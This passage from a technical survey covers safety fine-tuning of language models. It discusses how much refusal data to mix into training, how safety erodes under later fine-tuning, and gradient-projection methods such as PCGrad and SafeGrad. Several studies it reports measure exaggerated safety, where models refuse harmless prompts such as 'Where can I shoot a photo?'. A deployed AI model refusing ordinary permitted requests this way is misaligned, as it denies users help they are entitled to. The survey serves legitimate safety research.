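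Chen and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-2-7B. They first trained the base model on Orca, which they treated as the original safety data, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA for three epochs on 20,000 examples of a new task. For any positive penalty weight, the safety gap was smallest when the substitute data was Orca. It was larger with a version of Alpaca answered by GPT-4, which also wrote Orca's answers, and largest with the original Alpaca, where an older model answered the same requests. This agrees with the first bound.

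For the second bound, they compared different tasks at penalty weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The capability gap was smallest for a dataset of code changes, which has little in common with Orca's general instructions, and larger for Alpaca, which resembles Orca. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as difficulty and answer length, so overlap may not fully explain the result. These penalty weights correspond to safety shares of 9% to 47%, so the comparison doesn't cover the very small shares that matter most when safety data is scarce.

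A more serious weakness is that Orca isn't safety data. It consists of summarisation, reasoning and other everyday tasks, and Chen and colleagues cite its source as OpenOrca, which served as the *general* data in the 4,000-example experiment. Their "safety gap" is the loss on 20,000 Orca training examples. They didn't send the models harmful requests or measure ASR. The tests show how well a model retains one set of instructions while learning another, but refusals may behave differently.

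The theorems are also weaker than the paper's claim that lower overlap "provably improves" the trade-off. They give only upper bounds on the losses, and the actual losses may be far smaller. In the worked example, the first bound is $0.5/\lambda$. For a 10% share of safety data, it allows a safety loss of 4.5, while the true loss is 0.96. For a 3% share, it allows 16.2, which is more than the loss of 10 with no safety data at all. Reducing the overlap lowers the second bound but need not lower the actual capability loss. Proving that a trade-off is unavoidable would require a lower bound, showing that every model with a given level of safety must lose at least a certain amount of capability.

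## How much and what kind of safety data the alignment mixture needs

The weighted sum predicts that a small safety share can remove most of the safety loss if that loss is steep. Results from experiments on language models are broadly consistent with this. Training on a few hundred refusals makes a model much less likely to answer plainly worded harmful requests. The results differ on how much more safety data a developer can add before the model also refuses harmless requests, and on how much general data should go with it.

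Researchers have raised the safety share either by adding safety examples to a fixed set of general data, which also increases the number of safety examples, or by removing general data, which leaves that number unchanged. The same share can mean very different amounts of safety data, since about 10% is 2,000 safety examples in one of the experiments below and 100,000 in another.

### Adding safety data to a fixed mixture

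While developing Llama 2-Chat, Meta tested the effect of the share of safety data in the fine-tuning mixture. It fine-tuned the pretrained model for two epochs on each of six mixtures, which combined the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety data made up about 0.1% of the mixture when Meta used 1% of the pool, 2.7% when it used 25%, and 10% when it used the whole pool.

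The team scored the answers with its safety and helpfulness reward models. As the amount of safety data increased, the mean safety score rose sharply and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The mean helpfulness score stayed level, which the team attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data already in the mixture.

Some answers changed far more than the average. One prompt asked the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, and then invited her out for a slice. With half of the safety pool (5.3% of 950,000 examples), the model answered in character. With the whole pool, it declined the request and objected to the word "abomination", and its helpfulness score fell from 0.81 to 0.04.

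Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on a much smaller scale in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn them into instructions and write safe replies, most of them refusals. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca and trained LLaMA 7B on each mixture with LoRA for four epochs.

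| Safety examples | Total examples | Safety share | BoolQ | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0% | 77.2 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 20,100 | 0.5% | 76.9 | 79.7 | 31.2 |
| 500 | 20,500 | 2.4% | 77.1 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 4.8% | 77.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 2,000 | 22,000 | 9.1% | 77.1 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

BoolQ and PIQA test reading comprehension and physical common sense. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of a model's answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. The safety data did not clearly lower scores on any of the three.

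Without safety data, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness, as scored by a separate model, fell with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns.

The drawback appeared on 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". The model trained with 2,000 safety examples treated more than half of them as dangerous, a behavior called exaggerated safety. The capability benchmarks did not detect this because their questions rarely sound dangerous, so a developer who checked only harmfulness and BoolQ would have had no reason to stop at 500 examples.

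This experiment supports the common advice that about 3% safety data is enough, but only for direct requests. Bianchi and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they expected skilled attackers to get around the refusals.

### Diluting a fixed set of safety data

More recent experiments keep the safety examples fixed and vary the amount of general data. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* combined 4,000 safety examples with general data in mixtures ranging from 8,000 to 24,000 examples in total. As the mixture grew, the models kept more of their general ability but gained less safety.

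Comparing the 4,000 safety examples alone with the same examples plus 12,000 general ones from OpenOrca shows the size of this trade-off most clearly. In the table, ASR is for the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems. Every model had already been through an alignment stage, and the researchers updated all of its weights.

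| Model | Total examples | Safety share | ASR | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | – | 40.1% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | 4,000 | 100% | 0.05% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | 16,000 | 25% | 16.3% | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | – | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | 4,000 | 100% | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | 16,000 | 25% | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | none | – | 56.7% | 56.8 | 10.0 |
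| | 4,000 | 100% | 0% | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| | 16,000 | 25% | 29.4% | 55.5 | 14.4 |

After training on safety data alone, Llama and Mistral scored far below the 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. The researchers read the outputs and found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge was therefore over-refusal, and adding general data reversed it. But general data recovered only one of the eleven points that Qwen lost in mathematics.

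A 25% share of safety data (4,000 of 16,000 examples) seems to have helped Llama little on WildJailbreak, where its attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 18.3% to 15.3%. On SaladBench, another safety test, the same model's ASR fell from 24.6% to 3.2%. Whether that share is enough therefore depends on which attacks the developer is concerned about.

The loss of capability also depended on the training method. Training Llama on the 4,000 safety examples alone with LoRA lowered ASR to 0.5%, while MMLU stayed at 53.5 and MATH-500 at 45.6. A safety share of 100% was thus very damaging with the other method but did almost no harm with LoRA, at least on these benchmarks, which do not measure over-refusal directly.

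The choice of general data also matters. Mixing the safety examples with LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen instructions, gave the largest safety gain and the largest loss of general ability, while OpenOrca gave the smallest gain and the smallest loss. But LIMA has only about 1,000 examples, so its mixture also had a much higher share of safety data, unless the researchers repeated the LIMA examples.

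The proportion of safety data mattered less in a model that takes both images and text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 safety examples and between 0 and 15,000 general ones, so the safety share ranged from 100% down to 12%. On jailbreaks that use images, the model's safety score rose from 22 before training to between 99.6 and 100 with every mixture. Scores on a toxic-content test rose from 52 to between 83 and 86, with no clear trend as the safety share fell.

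General ability improved mainly with the first few thousand general examples. The score on a reasoning test fell from 61.3 to 50.8 after training on safety data alone. It recovered to 56.6 with 2,000 general examples and 59.1 with 8,000, but was 58.0 with 15,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixing in general data cannot fully remove the trade-off. It is unclear why dilution weakened refusals in the text models but not in this one. The text jailbreaks may have been harder, so the models needed a stronger tendency to refuse.

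### The Manacá scan

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the share of general data while developing a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the model for safety in a separate round after ordinary instruction training. Every safety mixture contained the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, plus enough general data to make up 10% to 60% of the mixture, in steps of 10 points. The totals below follow from those counts, and the over-refusal figure in the 30% row follows from a combined score they report.

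| General data | Total examples | Refusals as share of total | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,020 | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 30% | 2,600 | 59% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 |
| 40% | 3,030 | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 3,640 | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 4,550 | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Only the fall in over-refusal from 11 prompts to 2 is large enough to take seriously. Safety varied by at most two prompts out of 16, and the 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 16 runs from 64% to 97%. Over-refusal rose again at 60% general data, but only by two prompts. The researchers trained each mixture once, so chance variation between training runs could also account for this rise.

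Menezes and colleagues recommend 40% general data and describe 40–50% as the point where the curve bends. They acknowledge that the scan is exploratory and that the bend might fall elsewhere for a model of a different size. Their final model, trained with 48% general data, did well on larger tests, refusing 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. These results support the chosen mixture but don't show that it is better than nearby mixtures, because the researchers didn't run the larger tests on the others.

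### Why composition confounds the share

Two mixtures with the same safety share can produce very different models. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained every model on 256 safety examples and 1,024 Alpaca examples, a 20% safety share, and changed only the wording of the safety answers. Each answer contained a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request"), an explanation of why the request is harmful, or both. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, counting partial refusals of harmless prompts as refusals.

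| Content of safety answers | Harmful requests fulfilled (AdvBench) | Harmful requests fulfilled (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 2% | 2% | 61% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 52% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 29% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4% | 5% | 20% |

Changing the wording cut over-refusal by two thirds but led to a few more harmful answers. On four jailbreak benchmarks, the explanation-only model was about as safe as the model trained on both parts, with average scores of 20% and 21%. Kim and Kim infer that stock refusals encourage a model to react to superficial features of a request, because the same opening follows every harmful prompt.

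Zhang and colleagues found an even larger effect of content when they kept the safety data at 2,000 of 7,000 examples (29%). Training on safety data made up mostly of refusals gave a score of 99.6 on image-based jailbreaks, compared with 57.5 for safety data with fewer outright refusals. The refusal-heavy data did worse at identifying risks, scoring 67.3 against 76.8, because the model often began with an apology even when there was little danger.

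A model also needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. If every training prompt containing the word "kill" is harmful, a model can fit the data equally well by refusing whenever the word appears or by refusing requests to hurt someone. More harmful prompts of the same kind would fit both rules, but a helpful answer to "How can I kill weeds?" fits only the second. General data may contain few such prompts, so adding it can lower the proportion of safety data without teaching the model which requests it should answer. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that a lack of such examples had caused the exaggerated refusals in their models.

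An earlier step in the Manacá project supports this explanation. After the developers raised general data to about half of the mixture, the model still refused 8 of 34 harmless requests, including some about helping a friend in a crisis. They then increased the helpful examples from 145 to 280, partly by repeating good answers about crises, while the general share hardly changed. Refusals of harmless requests fell to 4 of 34, and refusals of harmful requests rose from 14 to 15 of 16.

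Larger experiments confirm that near-neighbours help. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, training on harmless jailbreak-like prompts cut the 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of similar prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%, but slightly raised ASR. Models trained on the harmful prompts that were hardest for them had a lower ASR than models trained on a random selection of harmful prompts (5.1% against 7.9%), but their over-refusal improved less.

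*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a similar trade-off within the harmless data. Its method builds harmless examples around "refusal triggers", the cues in harmful training prompts that a model learns to associate with refusing. In one test, it reduced ASR from 84.6% to 9.7% while causing much less over-refusal than ordinary safety training. Harmless examples that were less similar to the triggers lowered ASR further but caused more over-refusal.

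Safety data must also cover the forms that harmful requests take. Bianchi and colleagues compared safety examples written as questions ("How do I break into a house?") with the same number of examples on the same subjects written as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. Poor examples can also make a model less safe. *DataRx* reports that safety got worse when the proportion of BeaverTails examples in later fine-tuning was increased, and attributes this to noisy or low-quality answers.

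### How much safety survives later fine-tuning

The results so far describe models immediately after safety training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, also measured how much safety remained after benign fine-tuning. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model on about 52,000 general conversations and up to 7,774 safety examples, with prompts from BeaverTails and answers from Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then fine-tuned each model for three epochs on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations and their summaries. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. Each safety set in the table with fewer than 7,774 examples is a random sample of the full set.

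| Safety examples | Total examples | Safety share | Before later fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52,000 | 0% | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 53,000 | 1.9% | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000 | 57,000 | 8.8% | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 7,774 | 59,800 | 13.0% | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

A thousand safety examples cut unsafe answers by two thirds at first, but after fine-tuning on Alpaca the model was no safer than one trained without safety data. Models trained on the larger amounts were still safer after fine-tuning, although nearly a third of answers were unsafe even in the best case.

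Adding the last 2,774 safety examples reduced the rate of unsafe answers by about 3 points before later fine-tuning, but by 9 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 7 after fine-tuning on SAMSum. A developer who stops adding safety data when scores on the release tests level off could therefore give up a good deal of robustness. The experiment did not measure over-refusal, so it is unknown whether the extra examples made the model refuse more harmless requests. In the 13-billion-parameter version, only the full safety set left the model safer after fine-tuning on Alpaca than using no safety data.

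### Similarity to the later task

Hsiung and colleagues also asked which safety examples last best. They gave every safety example $z'$ a similarity score for a given later task,

$$s(z') = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{task}}|} \sum_{z \in D_{\text{task}}} \cos\big(f(z), f(z')\big),$$

where $D_{\text{task}}$ is the later task's data. The vector $f(z)$ is the internal representation that a chat model without safety training computes at the last token of example $z$, and the cosine measures how closely two such vectors point in the same direction. The researchers then built three safety sets of equal size: the examples with the highest scores, those with the lowest, and a random selection. They expected a model to lose its refusals more easily when the later data resembled its safety data. This idea of similarity is broader than the context overlap in Chen and colleagues' theorem, which counts only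 identical inputs and concerns the loss of capability.

An earlier version of the paper, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), includes the same experiment on two Gemma 2 models. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after benign fine-tuning for safety sets of 5,000 examples, or 8.8% of a 57,000-example alignment mixture. The last column shows the high-minus-low gap before later fine-tuning, averaged over the safety sets for four later tasks, two benign and two harmful.

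| Model | Later task | High similarity | Random | Low similarity | Gap after | Average gap before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Alpaca | 76.0% | 71.0% | 68.0% | 8.0 | 9.0 |
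| | SAMSum | 81.7% | 79.7% | 76.7% | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Alpaca | 65.7% | 66.3% | 62.3% | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| | SAMSum | 64.7% | 63.7% | 58.3% | 6.3 | 5.3 |

The low-similarity set gave a safer final model in all eight cases, and again in all eight with 1,000 safety examples. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, and Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point difference between random seeds, so any one gap could be due to chance. It is much harder to explain by chance why all 16 comparisons favored the low-similarity set.

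The paper's headline figure is a difference of up to 10.33 percentage points, which matches two comparisons in its tables. One uses Llama-2-13B with 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuned on SAMSum. The high-similarity versions of this model were already 6.3 points less safe on average before later fine-tuning, so not all of the gap reflects a difference in durability.

The other comparison used Llama-2-7B models trained on 5,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned on Alpaca with extra safety examples making up 3% of the new data. The low-similarity model gave 17.3% unsafe answers and the high-similarity model 27.7%. Without the extra safety data, the gap was 5 points. This comparison is better evidence about durability because the two models were almost equally safe before fine-tuning.

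The limit of 10.33 does not hold throughout the tables. For Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 safety examples, the gap after fine-tuning on SAMSum was 20 points. The direction reversed after Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on 100 openly harmful examples. With 5,000 safety examples and no added defence, the low-similarity model was 2.7 points less safe than the high-similarity one. Random selection also did worse than high similarity in 5 of the 16 benign comparisons, although it would fall between low and high similarity if erosion simply increased with similarity.

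A larger safety set usually made the final model safer than a smaller one chosen to be dissimilar to the later task. The full set of 7,774 examples outperformed the 5,000 least similar ones in seven of the eight benign comparisons, even though the additional examples were the ones most similar to the later task.

Selecting for low similarity could also conflict with the need for near-neighbours, because the harmful requests most like a company's ordinary work may be the ones its model most needs to distinguish from that work. The experiment did not test over-refusal, so it cannot show whether dropping these requests makes them harder to distinguish. A general-purpose developer also can't predict every later task, so the method suits a company that offers fine-tuning and can compare several aligned models with a customer's data.

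### Published shares and model size

Few developers publish the proportion of safety data they use, and the published figures are hard to compare. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) breaks down the supervised fine-tuning data into categories such as general English, code and reasoning but gives no separate figure for safety. It does report that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety. The larger model was also better at distinguishing adversarial requests from borderline ones.

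The Allen Institute for AI publishes its mixtures in full. Three safety datasets supplied 110,983 of Tulu 3's 939,344 SFT prompts, or 11.8%. Olmo 3 Instruct's mixture has almost the same number of safety prompts but is more than twice as large, so their share is 5.1%. Some of these prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones, so the share of refusals in each mixture is lower than these percentages.

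The share of safety data in Manacá's training depends on which training stages are counted. Its 1,539 refusals make up 44% of the 3,519 examples in its separate safety stage, but only 0.5% of the 294,742 examples in its instruction and safety training combined. A developer who copied the 44% figure into a single mixed stage would use about 80 times as much safety data as one who copied the 0.5% figure.

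Other experiments give mixed support to Meta's finding that smaller models need more safety data. Hsiung and colleagues found that with 1,000 random safety examples in 53,000, Gemma-2-2B gave unsafe answers to 40.7% of harmful requests and Gemma-2-9B to 17.7%. But with the same amount of safety data, Llama-2-13B gave unsafe answers more often than Llama-2-7B, at 28.7% against 21.7%.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, the smaller model had more trouble recognising harmless requests than refusing harmful ones. After training on harmful prompts alone, the 3-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of about 1%, lower than the 8-billion-parameter model's. But it refused 44–55% of plain harmless requests, while the larger model refused about a third. Adding a similar harmless prompt for each harmful one cut the smaller model's refusals of plain harmless requests to 14–19%.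 A higher proportion of refusals in the training data would probably not have helped it.

### Why no single percentage transfers

The proportion of safety data a model needs may depend on what it learned before the alignment stage. Meta's developers observed that models whose pretraining text was filtered less aggressively needed fewer examples to reach reasonable safety, possibly because a model trained on more harmful text can recognise harmful requests more easily. If so, the same proportion of safety data will have different effects on two base models of equal size whose pretraining text was filtered differently.

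The training objective matters too. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* trained Qwen2.5-7B with either SFT or DPO on 4,000 safety and 12,000 general examples, a 25% safety share. SFT reduced ASR on WildJailbreak from 40.1% to 16.3%, while DPO reduced it only to 30.0%. DPO preserved more mathematical ability, scoring 69.2 on MATH-500 against 61.4 for SFT. The two runs used different general data, so the objective may not explain the whole difference, but a safety share chosen for one objective would be a poor guide to the other.

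If a developer expands a mixture from 20,000 examples to 2 million, keeping a 3% share of safety data means going from 600 safety examples to 60,000. Keeping the original 600 would reduce the share to 0.03%. None of these experiments varies the number of safety examples and the amount of general data independently while keeping the model and data sources the same, so they don't show whether to preserve the share, the number or something in between. Until such an experiment exists, the developer has to train several mixtures and compare their ASR, over-refusal and capability, both at release and after a trial round of benign fine-tuning.

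## When safety and capability updates conflict

Finding a good proportion of safety data takes many training runs, and even the best proportion may reduce capability. Another approach leaves the data unchanged and removes the part of the safety or capability objective's update that would harm the other objective. How well this works depends on how often the two objectives conflict, where in the network they conflict, and whether conflict at a single training step predicts anything about the finished model.

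### Measuring conflict

Let $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradients of the task loss and the safety loss at the current weights $\theta$. A gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. After a small step of size $\eta$ on the task alone, the safety loss changes by

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{task}}) - L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_{\text{task}}.$$

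If the dot product is negative, learning the task raises the safety loss. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients *conflicting* when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths, so it has the same sign as the dot product.

A model with two parameters might have the gradients $g_{\text{task}} = (4, 2)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (-2, 1)$. Their dot product is $-6$ and their cosine is $-0.6$. The average of the two gradients is $(1, 1.5)$. Its dot product with the safety gradient is $-0.5$, so a step based on the average slightly raises the safety loss. The task gradient dominates the average because it is twice as long as the safety gradient.

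Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, projects each gradient onto the directions perpendicular to the other. For the task gradient this gives

$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}} = (4,2) + 1.2\,(-2,1) = (1.6,\, 3.2),$$

whose dot product with the safety gradient is zero. The same operation turns the safety gradient into $(-0.8, 1.6)$. The table compares three updates for a step size of 0.01, using the approximation above. Each update is half the sum of its two gradients, so that they are comparable.

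| Update | Direction | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | (1, 1.5) | −0.070 | +0.005 |
| Project both gradients | (0.4, 2.4) | −0.064 | −0.016 |
| Project only the task gradient | (−0.2, 2.1) | −0.034 | −0.025 |

A projected update is a weighted sum of the original gradients. In the last row, $g'_{\text{task}} + g_{\text{safe}}$ equals $g_{\text{task}} + 2.2\,g_{\text{safe}}$, so projection has the same effect as raising the safety penalty weight from 1 to 2.2 for that step. Projection raises this weight only when the gradients conflict, while a fixed data share keeps it constant.

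### What PCGrad guarantees

With more than two tasks, PCGrad compares each task's gradient with the others in random order, projects it only when they conflict (their cosine is negative), and then adds up the results.

Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", because a small enough step along the average gradient still lowers the combined loss. They expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss curves sharply upwards along the step. A step of ordinary size then improves the task with the longer gradient less, and damages the other task more, than their gradients predict.

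The single-step theorem guarantees that PCGrad reaches a lower combined loss than ordinary training only when all three conditions hold. With a cosine of $-0.6$, one gradient must be at least three times as long as the other. In the example it is only twice as long, so the guarantee doesn't apply, even though projection stopped the safety loss from rising.

For two convex losses and a small step size, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the combined loss or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed and projection reduces both to zero. The second outcome is unlikely with noisy gradients and many parameters, but unavoidable with one parameter. In the earlier example with losses $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and $10x^2$, the gradients are opposed everywhere between 0 and 1, so PCGrad would not move from any starting point in that range. Projecting only the task gradient would instead push $x$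 to 0, giving up the task entirely.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for lacking a clear objective at each step. It also notes that PCGrad needs the random order to work well, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right. When the user's gradient and the safety gradient conflict, *NeuronGuard* (2026), a defence for later fine-tuning, picks one of them at random to correct, so that neither objective always gives way.

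### SafeGrad

SafeGrad always corrects the task gradient. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, designed it for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the task gradient on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the safety gradient on a batch from a small trusted set of safety examples.
3. If their dot product is negative, project the task gradient with the formula above.
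4. Update the weights using $g'_{\text{task}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}}$, where $\rho$ is a chosen weight, normally 1.

The safety loss also differs from the loss used in ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of a frozen copy of the original aligned model. At each position, the model is therefore trained on a target probability for every possible token, rather than only on the one correct token that a refusal specifies.

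Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification, replacing between 5% and 25% of them with harmful examples. Each defence had 100 safety examples. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of harmful test requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Method | 5% harmful data | 25% harmful data | Average of five levels | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
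| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 49.4% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 37.5% | 22.8% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad does better than mixing in the safety examples only as the proportion of harmful data increases. At 5% harmful data, the two methods did equally well. SafeGrad also kept unsafe answers below 6% on average with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

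The projection may not account for all of SafeGrad's safety benefit. Mixing 100 safety examples with 1,000 others gives the safety loss a penalty weight of about 0.1, whereas SafeGrad gives it a weight of 1 even before projecting. The KL loss also contributes. With only 10 safety examples, models trained with SafeGrad gave 4.6% unsafe answers using the KL loss and 31.5% using the ordinary one. Yi and colleagues' main ablations vary the loss, the number of safety examples and $\rho$, but none removes only the projection.

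SafeGrad also needs more GPU resources than ordinary fine-tuning. It used 27.71 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory (memory multiplied by time), compared with 7.32, mainly because it has to run the frozen copy as well. With the ordinary safety loss, SafeGrad used 14.43 gigabyte-hours, but unsafe answers rose from 4.4% to 11.7%.

When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, the cosine between the task and safety gradients was 0.02. It fell to −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 with harmful data alone. The gradients therefore did not conflict on average during benign fine-tuning, which left the projection little to remove, although individual batches could still conflict. Any protection would have to come mostly from the safety gradient that SafeGrad adds at every step.

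### Which attention heads conflict

A cosine over all the weights can hide differences between parts of a network. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, measured conflict separately for each attention head, a component that determines which earlier tokens a layer draws information from. They gave each head $h$ the score

$$C(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\, g_{\text{util}}(h)\big)}{2}\;\exp\big(\tilde H_{\text{gen}}(h) - \tilde H_{\text{safe}}(h)\big),$$

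where $g_{\text{util}}$ is the gradient on general questions. To obtain the $\tilde H$ terms, they switched off one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much general accuracy and refusals changed. A head scores highest if its gradients conflict and it matters much more for general ability than for refusals.

The researchers then trained three models on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. They updated either all the heads, the quarter with the highest scores or the quarter with the lowest. The table shows the results with ordinary SFT and with PCGrad, averaged over three random seeds. Safety is the average percentage of attacks resisted on three benchmarks.

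| Model | Heads updated | MMLU, SFT | MMLU, PCGrad | Safety, SFT | Safety, PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 59.4 | – | 67.2 | – |
| | all | 46.3 | 57.9 | 90.6 | 89.8 |
| | high-conflict | 48.5 | 60.2 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| | low-conflict | 55.7 | 60.2 | 92.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 68.6 | – | 57.3 | – |
| | all | 67.8 | 67.5 | 88.7 | 77.0 |
| | high-conflict | 65.7 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
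| | low-conflict | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 47.0 | – | 50.1 | – |
| | all | 38.5 | 53.1 | 73.0 | 58.9 |
| | high-conflict | 27.8 | 51.4 | 70.2 | 68.6 |
| | low-conflict | 47.6 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Without projection, updating the low-conflict heads preserved more knowledge than updating the high-conflict heads in all three models. In Mistral the difference was almost 20 points, although updating the low-conflict heads improved safety less.

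Much of the benefit came simply from training fewer heads. Llama averaged 36.8 on four general benchmarks after training all heads, 57.8 after training a random quarter of them, and 61.3 after training the low-conflict quarter. Cai and colleagues also report a strong correlation between conflict scores and capability loss, but they calculated it from only four groups of heads per model.

PCGrad restored almost all of Llama's lost MMLU score with little loss of safety. In Mistral, it also removed most of the safety gain when all heads were trained. The MMLU figures probably overstate PCGrad's benefit, since it took its capability gradients from 500 MMLU questions. On grade-school mathematics, the other benchmark where Llama lost most, PCGrad raised Llama's score when all heads were trained from 20.8 to 71.0, still below the original 87.4. But when the researchers trained a random quarter of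 Qwen's heads, PCGrad lowered Qwen's score on the same test from 71.4 to 36.2.

These experiments changed only the query projections, the matrices that help determine which tokens each attention head attends to. They did not change the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a model's weights. The scores were also computed before training, and conflict may move to other heads as the weights change. Scoring takes about a minute per head, or roughly 17 hours for the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

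Finding heads with less conflict doesn't mean safety occupies a separate part of the model. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the difference between each model's weights before and after alignment and found the directions that accounted for most of it. If these directions were specific to safety, removing them from a later update should reduce harmfulness without affecting usefulness.

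Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with harmful examples mixed in, then removed the alignment directions from the resulting weight changes. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate but damaged mathematical ability less. They conclude that any change along the alignment directions has a large effect on behaviour. A defence that blocks these directions would therefore also block useful learning.

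### Low-rank safety updates

LoRA limits each weight change to a few directions without first identifying which ones matter for safety. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* trained three models with LoRA on safety data alone, and Llama kept nearly all of its measured ability. The other two kept much more ability than with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Qwen scored 70.2 on MATH-500, about 10 points more than with full fine-tuning, and Mistral scored 53.4 on MMLU, about 47 points more. However, LoRA left these two models with an attack success rate (ASR) of 7–8% on WildJailbreak, whereas full fine-tuning reduced it almost to zero.

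According to the paper, LoRA does less damage because its changes are nearly perpendicular to the directions the original model uses most. The researchers compared the eight main input directions of each original weight matrix with those of the change that training made to it. The highest similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. LoRA's changes were larger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers, so their size cannot explain why they did less damage.

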